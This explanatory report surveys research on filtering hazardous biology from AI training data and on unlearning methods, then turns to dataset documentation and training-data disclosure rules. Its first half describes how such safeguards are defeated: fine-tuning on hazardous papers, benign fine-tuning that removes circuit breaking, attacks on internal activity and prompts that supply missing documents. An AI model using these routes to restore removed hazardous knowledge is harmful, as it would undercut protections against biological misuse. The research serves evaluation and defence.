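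## Does knowledge left out of training stay out?

Knowledge left out of training mostly stays out, but anyone who can change the model can add it later, and any user can put it in a prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI took models trained on filtered data and fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of papers related to biological threats. These models still did worse on questions about the subject than a model trained on unfiltered data. But when the prompt included a document with the answer, they did almost as well.

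Ten harmless examples can restore knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove from a model, because most of that knowledge is still there. A model trained on filtered data has only what the filter missed and must learn the rest. Filtering therefore protects a model more when teaching it the missing knowledge takes more text, computing power and skill.

### How EleutherAI filtered its data

Kyle O'Brien and Stephen Casper led the study, with colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They released it in August 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion more tokens in a final stage called annealing. Half of the annealing data was web text, and the rest was mainly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of questions and instructions.

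The researchers used more scientific data than usual in this stage so that the unfiltered model would learn a fair amount of hazardous biology. That model scored just over 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so filtering had more hazardous knowledge to remove than in Anthropic's experiment.

The filter could work in two steps. The first step used a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. A language model had extracted them from the papers behind the WMDP questions, and the researchers dropped any that were too common in general biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second step, a small classifier determined which of the flagged documents to keep.

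The "strong" filter removed everything the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but used the classifier on the annealing data, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. The researchers replaced the removed documents with flagged ones that the classifier had approved, so that the model would still train on about as much science.

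Filtering added very little to the cost of training. In the most expensive version, which used the classifier in both stages, building and running the filter took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training a model took $3.14 \times 10^{22}$, so the filter added

$$\frac{2.62 \times 10^{20}}{3.14 \times 10^{22}} \approx 0.83\%$$

On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, the blocklist flagged 98 percent of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch. EleutherAI was surprised that removing so much harmless text did so little damage and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

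### Checking that the models weren't guessing

A model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, and three other language models scored between 50 and 55 percent when they saw the answers without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three guessed correctly, which left 868. They also used a second format that shows the model each answer separately and counts the one it considers most likely as its choice.

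The filter might also have removed examples of multiple-choice tests, leaving the model bad at the format rather than ignorant of the subject. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one about 36 million tokens of practice questions on other subjects. Both improved by about 2 points on WMDP, so the gap between them remained.

The table gives the main results in percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent in the first three columns of results.

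| Filter | WMDP biology, options shown | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Classifier used in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the options shown, the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above guessing, half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead. Some of that 9-point lead may still come from guessing, because the researchers removed only the questions that all three of the other models had guessed. The filter therefore removed at least half of the knowledge the test could measure, and possibly nearly all of it.

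Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. It scored 54.1 percent on that test, and the unfiltered model scored 47.1 percent. But EleutherAI also reports a LAMBADA score of 51.9 percent for the unfiltered model, so this gain probably doesn't mean that filtering improved the model.

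The researchers scored high-school and college biology separately and found only minor effects. They left MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions out of both the biology and non-biology scores because the questions overlap too much with WMDP. The results therefore don't show how much legitimate virology knowledge a filtered model loses, although virology is one of the subjects closest to the removed material.

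### How much fine-tuning did the filtered models resist?

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard somewhat like RMU. Circuit breaking trains a small addition to the model that redirects the internal activity produced by hazardous text, so that later layers can't use it. They also tested a version that toughens the safeguard by disturbing the model's internal activity during this training in ways meant to bring out the hazardous knowledge.

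Before anyone tampered with the models, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on tests that showed the answer options, and it held up better against prompts that contained 16 solved examples. Filtering did slightly better on tests that hid the options and held up better against prompts found by automated search.

Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. The researchers trained each model for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of WMDP's hazardous-biology papers. The longest of ten earlier attacks that EleutherAI lists for comparison ran for 3,000 steps, and most ran for far fewer. The test was also demanding because the exam questions came from the same collection of papers. The models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a little of this training. The filtered models improved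 too, but ended noticeably below that level. Filtering also held up better than RMU in Rathi and Radford's experiments with medicine.

The result was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change. This matters for open-weight models because companies routinely fine-tune them on their own documents and could accidentally remove a safeguard.

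The filtered models were weak against one kind of attack, which directly altered their internal activity. These attacks raised the models' scores when the answer options were visible, but not when they were hidden. The researchers suspect that the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to these attacks.

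#### Is 300 million tokens enough?

EleutherAI calls its models resistant to tampering rather than robust, because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what the models saw in training, is not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably continue for several thousand.

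The researchers think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding the right text. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless substitute. That figure is only a rough guide to what an attacker would spend, since it includes writing the exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. The researchers also say nobody understands well how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it. Filtering therefore probably stops people with little data or expertise, but may only delay a well-funded group.

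### What happens when someone supplies the missing document?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information they had never learned. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP's papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it. The remaining gap may exist because some background knowledge helps a model understand an abstract.

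A model can still use knowledge that was filtered out of its training data if the prompt supplies it. A good filter will always have this limitation, because it removes one subject and leaves the model's general ability to read and reason intact.

Circuit breaking can help here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text even when the user supplies that text. Models with both safeguards usually failed to answer even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, after which the model can use the abstract again. None of the tested defences withstood fine-tuning followed by supplied documents. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do both, so combining the safeguards makes more sense for a closed model.

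#### Do search tools make filtering pointless?

A model that can search the web can find the documents filtered out of its training data, which is one reason Jerry Wei at Anthropic expected filtering to become less useful. O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that such a model probably gives an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the same search tool without the model.

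This is convincing for the kind of question they tested. They had asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract, so someone who found the right abstract would hardly need a model. The argument is weaker when someone has to find many technical sources, understand them and combine them into a plan. In Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4, both groups could use the internet, but the group that also had the model wrote much better plans.

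That trial doesn't answer the question either, because it didn't include a model known to lack hazardous knowledge. Repeating it with one model trained on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, both with search tools, would show how much filtering reduces the help a model gives.

EleutherAI sees an advantage in a closed model being able to use documents supplied to it. A company could give vetted scientists access to a database of dual-use research and keep it from everyone else. The scientists would then have most of the missing knowledge, and the company wouldn't have to train a second model.

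### Can false facts protect a model better than missing ones?

O'Brien and colleagues expected that training a filtered model on incorrect biology would make it even harder to misuse. Anthropic researchers had already shown on a smaller scale that training on invented documents can change what a model believes. O'Brien's team had Claude rewrite WMDP's hazardous-biology papers in two ways. One version replaced technical names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. The other kept each paper's topic but filled it with irrelevant high-school material about cells. The team added these documents to the annealing data.

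The plan failed. The false documents slightly slowed relearning when the test showed the answer options, but otherwise they didn't help, and they often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing on biology tests, since false statements shouldn't teach true facts. They also suspect that the documents never gave the models a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude had rewritten each document separately.

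### Why filtering works better on facts than on behaviour

Filtering kept knowledge of hazardous biology out of these models, but Li and colleagues had found that models trained with some toxic text were easier to steer away from toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is better at keeping out precise scientific facts than at preventing bad behaviour. Such facts come from a small number of documents, and a model that never saw them can't easily work them out. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick up such behaviour from almost any text.

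They tested this idea on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' work on safety pretraining, one of which was trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and much easier to get to comply by including examples of compliance in the prompt. This fits the explanation, but one pair of small models isn't strong evidence for a general rule.

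### What if nobody can label all the hazardous text?

A filter can remove only the text it detects, so researchers have looked for training methods that still work when some hazardous text is unlabelled.

#### Confining the knowledge to one part of the model

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the technique on which GRAM is based. Text labelled as hazardous can change only the parameters in a chosen part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

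The method can also capture knowledge from related text that nobody labelled, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the chosen part of the network has learned something useful about a subject, the model uses it to predict other text on the same subject. Because those predictions are already fairly good, training teaches the rest of the network less about the subject. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal activity. After training, that dimension was also strongly associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento".

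One experiment compared gradient routing with filtering as ways to keep a small model trained on children's stories from learning about trees and forests. When all the stories mentioning them were labelled, the filtered model was the hardest to retrain on the subject. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

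For a more realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed what it learned from 20 virology-related words into a chosen part of the model. Deleting that part at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of hazardous biology. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then tried to restore the biology with two documents. Loss was then 0.182 higher than the original model's on hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, so the deletion was selective but its effect was modest.

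Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method. They divide the parameters into a small set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and a large set $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. For a labelled hazardous text $x$, training changes only the small set:

$$\theta_{\text{forget}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{forget}} - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{forget}}} L(x), \qquad \theta_{\text{retain}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{retain}}$$

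Here $L(x)$ is the model's prediction error on the text and $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment. They switch the small set off for some of the text labelled harmless, so that the model learns to work without it. Text with an uncertain label can change both sets. After training, they set $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ to zero.

They first measured how much unlabelled material gets through by training models on stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish from the trained models. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the removal, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The share that got through after removal fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

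Shilov and colleagues then removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for RMU. But it also took 92 million tokens with a strict filter that dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, and 85 million with a filter that dropped only biology. The new method preserved more knowledge of those neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did, but training took about 5 to 6 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

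The models were too small for a test like WMDP, so these results only measure how well the models predicted text. Roland and colleagues have since tested GRAM on much larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect their own method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to supplied documents.

#### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean, with Korean as the unwanted material, and another only on English. They then used distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce another model's predictions. The bilingual model was the student, and they trained it until its predictions were almost identical to the English-only model's, even on Korean text.

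Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had now forgotten Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A new student with random starting parameters, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model. Two models can therefore give the same answers but differ greatly in how easily someone can restore the missing knowledge.

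A developer can use this result by unlearning a subject in the usual way and then distilling the model into a new one, which picks up the visible behaviour and leaves the hidden knowledge behind. Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper method called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's parameters $\theta$ by mixing in random noise $N$, and then repairs the model through distillation:

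$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

A larger $\alpha$ erases more of the original parameters, which makes the unlearning last longer but means the repair takes more computation. $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80 percent as much computation as that retraining, on top of the computation used to train the original model, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

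Those figures come from removing Korean or multiplication and division from small models. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google. It slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers blame the short repair stage, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power could test that explanation.

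*DETER* (2026) explores another approach, suppressing a subject during pretraining so that teaching it to the model later takes more fine-tuning.

### Larger models and stronger reasoning

None of these experiments used a model close to the size of today's leading ones. Training one of EleutherAI's models took about $3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below $10^{26}$, which is about 3,000 times as many. Among the models tested, filtering removed more knowledge as models grew, both in Rathi and Radford's experiments and in those of Roland and colleagues, but larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to get the knowledge back.

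A capable model might also work out the filtered material from the science left in its training data. Cloud and colleagues raised this possibility in 2024, noting that general biology includes much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon. A related problem has already appeared in genome models, which learn from genetic sequences instead of text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that leaving certain viral data out of their training did not durably prevent the related abilities.

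The best recent evidence on reasoning comes from *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), which tested five open models on a very large set of facts, many of them about local Arabic culture. The models reasoned up to twice as much about facts they didn't know as about facts they did, but at least 98.8 percent of that extra reasoning ended in a wrong answer. This suggests that reasoning can't replace missing facts when the facts are arbitrary, like the date of a local festival. Scientific facts are more closely connected, so a model that understands the principles may be able to derive some details. EleutherAI's models had no training in extended reasoning, so their low scores don't show whether a stronger reasoner could do this.

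## Did data documentation change practice?

Data documentation has become more common since 2018, but there is little evidence that it changed how people build or choose datasets. In 2023, fewer than a third of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, had any written description. Leading AI companies disclosed little about their training data until the European Union was about to enforce a disclosure law, and most of the summaries they have published since omit details listed in the law's template.

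### What the documents ask for

In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a list of questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, and who distributes and maintains it. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for collections of text and speech. It records who the speakers and annotators were, which variety of a language they used and in what setting. For comments used to train a toxicity filter, for instance, a data statement describing the annotators' language backgrounds would have shown developers that many annotators didn't know African American English.

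A dataset card is Hugging Face's form of data documentation, a page that appears alongside the dataset. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) lists the five sections of the card's template, which describe the dataset's purpose and languages, its structure, how its makers created it, considerations for using it, and practical matters such as the licence. The section on considerations is the most relevant to safety because it is meant to cover social impact, biases and other known limitations.

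These documentation formats were meant to encourage dataset makers to reflect on their data, help users choose datasets more carefully, and allow outsiders to hold both to account.

### How many datasets have a card?

Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues counted the dataset cards on Hugging Face on 4 July 2022 for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). Of 6,758 datasets, 71.52 percent had no card or an empty one. Yang and colleagues made a similar count on 16 March 2023. The number of datasets with a non-empty card had almost quadrupled, from 1,925 to 7,433, but the total number of datasets had grown nearly as fast, to 24,065, so the share with a non-empty card rose only from 28.5 to 30.9 percent. Another 27 percent had an empty card file.

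The most popular datasets had much more complete documentation. Among datasets with a card, 86.0 percent of the 100 most downloaded had something in all five sections, compared with 7.9 percent of those with no downloads. Datasets with a card also accounted for 95.0 percent of all downloads, so most downloads were of datasets with at least some description.

Yang and colleagues claim only a correlation between documentation and downloads, which doesn't show that users prefer documented datasets. Just 82 datasets accounted for 80 percent of downloads, and popularity may lead to documentation, since a widely used dataset has more people who can write a card and more who will ask for one. To test whether cards affect people's choices, someone would have to add cards to a random selection of datasets and see whether downloads changed.

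The sections people leave blank are mostly the ones a reader would need to judge possible harm. In a random sample of 321 cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that 68 percent had at least some content in the description, 17 percent in the account of how the makers created the dataset, and 9 percent in the considerations for use. Only 12 percent identified the annotators, and 41 percent gave the licence. Even in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, considerations for use made up only 2.1 percent of the text.

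People do write documentation that helps others load the data. A third of the dataset cards that Yang and colleagues studied had a section on usage, though the template doesn't ask for one. People who filled in the considerations section wrote about 98 words on average, and some gave specific warnings, such as that fewer than half the speakers in a set of recordings were women. The template can therefore lead to useful warnings, but few people use it to write them.

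Both counts are several years old. The number of datasets on the site was then doubling every 18 weeks, so the percentages may be quite different in 2026.

### Do people reflect when they write one?

Interviews suggest that answering a datasheet's questions doesn't reliably make people think about harm. In 2022 Heger and colleagues asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company to answer questions from the datasheet. The participants generally didn't connect the questions with the harms a dataset might cause, and they had trouble working out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know. Because the sample was small and came from one company, the study is better at identifying obstacles than at showing how common they are.

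The participants wanted software to fill in as much of the documentation as possible. This would save time, but Gebru and colleagues had advised against it because dataset makers who don't write the answers themselves have no reason to reflect on them. Software could add a dataset's size and format without much loss, but it is less suited to explaining why the makers left some people's writing out.

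Academic conferences have given researchers a stronger reason to write documentation. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, opened a track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021. It required authors to document their data and suggested datasheets and data statements as possible formats. Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed 60 datasets from the track's first three years and found that the documentation of environmental footprint, ethical considerations and data management most needed improvement.

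In 2025 the track began to require a machine-readable file describing each dataset, in a format called Croissant. Organisers can check automatically whether the file exists and is valid, and search tools can use it to find datasets. But a valid file can still describe the dataset's risks poorly.

### Did documentation change anyone's decisions?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd, who gave 23 machine-learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it. Eleven of them also received a datasheet. These eleven read it and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others, which supports the hope that documentation helps users notice problems. However, they were given a completed datasheet and knew that someone was observing them. Noticing a problem is also only the first step towards choosing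 different data.

In one prominent case outside the laboratory, however, clear documentation of a dataset's risk did not stop developers from using it. When LAION released its collection of more than five billion captioned images in 2022, it recommended the collection for research and advised against using it to build finished products. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of the collection, became a commercial product within months.

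Outsiders' documentation has had more visible effects. In 2021, two years after Google built C4, Dodge and colleagues showed which texts the dataset's word list had removed. RefinedWeb's developers cited that work and experiments by Welbl and colleagues when they explained their choices for the web dataset, which was released in 2023. To avoid adding biases, they used classifiers only to identify languages and screened out adult material only by web address. This is a clear case of documentation changing how a dataset was built, although the documentation came from outsiders' research papers, not the makers' datasheets.

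Audits have also led makers to withdraw datasets. MIT took down its 80 Million Tiny Images dataset in 2020, after Prabhu and Birhane reported slurs among its labels. LAION took its largest dataset offline in December 2023, after David Thiel at Stanford found links to images of child sexual abuse, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. In both cases outsiders held the makers to account, as the designers of datasheets had hoped, but they did it by inspecting the public data. A datasheet would probably not have revealed either problem, because the makers apparently didn't know the extent of it.

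Documenting data can also discourage developers from documenting it later. In its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, Meta named its data sources, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors who sued Meta that July used the disclosure in their complaint. In its Llama 2 paper, published the same month, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources. The timing doesn't prove that legal risk was the reason for the change, but other developers could see that a detailed list of sources might be used against them in court.

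### What companies disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, is the longest-running measure of what AI companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it states the size of its training data. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report these averages:

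| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources, gathered by the researchers | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports by the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports by 7 companies; the researchers gathered the rest | 41 |

The 2024 and 2025 editions measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that companies opened up in 2024 and then became secretive again. The 2025 edition added 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only 9 unchanged. Its requirements were also stricter. A company used to get a point for a vague list of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to say which ones it specifically trained the model to have.

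The companies changed too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the scores of the four newcomers as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been

$$\frac{13 \times 40.69 - (32 + 26 + 14 + 14)}{9} \approx 49$$

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the difference from 2024.

Much of the earlier rise also came from a change in method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on every indicator, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Asking evidently led companies to disclose more, at least while they were willing to answer. That year, 14 of the 19 companies contacted sent a report, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for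 a firm that sells to businesses.

Some of the decline reflected an actual drop in disclosure. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The fall in participation is also a change in practice, regardless of how the scores are judged.

Companies scored poorly on training data in every edition, so this finding doesn't depend on comparing editions. In 2025 they averaged 31 percent for disclosing how they acquired data and 15 percent for disclosing its basic properties, such as size, languages and subjects. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed none of these properties. Google scored 33 percent on acquisition, Anthropic 25 percent and OpenAI 8 percent. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

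Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But IBM got full marks for both data acquisition and data properties, so secrecy is partly a choice. Companies may also face different pressures from their customers. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses, including IBM, scored about five times as many points as the others on the resources used to build their models. A business that plans to build on a model would want to know whether the data could get it into legal trouble.

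### What European law requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the data used to train each general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks). The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially under copyright and data-protection law. Safety plays a small part. Companies must describe how they removed illegal content, for example, but no part of the summary template specifically covers dual-use knowledge.

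The European Commission's AI Office published the template on 24 July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its three parts. The first identifies the company, the model and the broad types of data. The second covers public datasets, licensed and other private data, material the company crawled from websites, data from its users, and synthetic data. The third covers how the company respected website owners' requests not to use their content and how it removed illegal material.

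For crawled data, a company has to list the top 10 percent of the domain names it collected from. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear whether the 10 percent applied overall or to each type of content, such as text and images. It was also unclear how to measure the size of the content. Companies could use this ambiguity to disclose less.

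WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* sets out the stages in which the requirement took effect. Models released in the EU since 2 August 2025 need a summary straight away, but the AI Office could only enforce this from 2 August 2026. Older models have until 2 August 2027. The civil-society group Open Future worried, in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, that companies might present new versions of old models as updates to get the later deadline.

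The law also limits what the AI Office checks. The office can verify that a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't investigate whether the company used a particular work, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Copyright owners still have to prove that in court. In *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025), the European Federation of Journalists joined other media and creative groups in criticising the template because they had wanted more detailed disclosure.

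### When did companies start to comply?

Most leading companies waited until enforcement was close. In January 2026, more than five months after the requirement took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. They also found a similar file for Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the required summary. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. In March, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, still reported no summaries from the leading developers.

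Open Future offered two explanations in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. Each company may have been waiting for another to publish the first complete summary, since nobody could be fined until August. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all rely on much the same public data. The first explanation fits what happened next. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted summaries from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

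By early December, the Trinity College Dublin lab had found 80 summaries, according to its running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It judged that another 46 models needed a summary but didn't have one. Microsoft had already published documents for some models that don't need a summary until 2027, including Phi-1, from 2023.

The law has therefore changed what companies publish far more clearly than any voluntary format did, though the change is still incomplete. The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the number of missing ones more than doubled, partly because companies kept releasing models. Those missing in December included the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. The lab describes this list as preliminary, and some models on it may not need their own summary if they are only modified versions of others.

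### How good are the summaries?

Blankvoort and colleagues, who run the lab's assessments, grade each summary on up to 242 questions. One question might ask whether the company gave its name, and another whether it listed its crawlers. An answer gets 1 point if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and more important questions count for more. For a group of questions with scores $s_i$ and weights $w_i$, the percentage amounts to

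$$100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with questions that don't apply left out. The researchers combine these scores into two grades. "Transparency" covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" covers whether people can find and understand it well enough to act on it. The table shows some of the grades from early December 2026.

| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
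|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

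Small developers of open models got the best grades, while most leading companies got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The small developers have fewer resources, so the template is probably not too much work for the large ones.

A summary could meet the legal standard and still get a poor grade, because the researchers treat optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that disclose more than the minimum. They also chose the weights themselves. One person scored each of the first five documents and a second checked the scores, which is less reliable than having two people score them independently.

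A developer with simple data also has far less to explain than a company that crawls much of the web. Bria trained its model only on licensed images, for which the template requires relatively little information, and scored 100 percent for transparency in six of eight sections.

Small differences between grades mean little. The researchers say the overall score is the average of the section scores, but the usefulness scores they published for SpeakLeash's model average about 83 percent, and its overall score is 71 percent. A discrepancy of this size is too small to explain the gap between an A and a D.

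#### What the summaries leave out

The lab's account of what companies left out is more informative than the grades. In August the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most companies said they used Common Crawl but didn't say which version. Common Crawl regularly publishes new collections, and someone who knew which one a company used could search it for their own work. Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name their crawlers, so website owners can't tell which ones to block.

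Vague wording was another problem. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter out illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them for the model being documented. Google covered a family of models in one document even though it had trained them differently. The summary for xAI's Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material in the section on illegal content, so readers can't tell from the summary whether xAI removed it.

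The summaries were also hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab came across several almost by accident, on pages separate from the model's other documentation. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. The law requires companies to publish the summary alongside the model so that the people it is meant to help can find it.

Few developers have responded to the criticism in detail. Blankvoort and colleagues asked the four developers that had published labelled summaries by January to discuss their grades, and only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote their paper. It accepted the problems they found and promised to address them in its next summary. The summary for its later model, Apertus v1.5, kept the A+ for usefulness but dropped from an A to a B+ for transparency.

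### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, didn't name the companies but said the requests went to developers that had not published a training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and risk.

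The requests give the summaries more force than a datasheet has ever had. A company that ignores a request can receive a second and then a fine for not answering. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules themselves up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so outsiders can report a missing or misleading summary.

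The first requests focused on companies that had published nothing. A harder test will be whether the office also challenges published summaries that contain little information. In early December, the AI Accountability Lab said the investigation into the summaries was still under way.

### California's disclosure law

California passed its own law, AB 2013, in 2024. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in the state has had to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data if the system was released or substantially modified since January 2022. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal information, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. Systems used only for security, operating aircraft,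 or national defence are exempt.

AB 2013 covers older systems than the EU rules currently do, but it has no standard template and sets no specific penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic posted statements under it, mostly describing broad categories such as public web pages, licensed material and data from users. Readers can learn from these statements what types of data a company uses, but not whether it used a particular dataset with a known problem.

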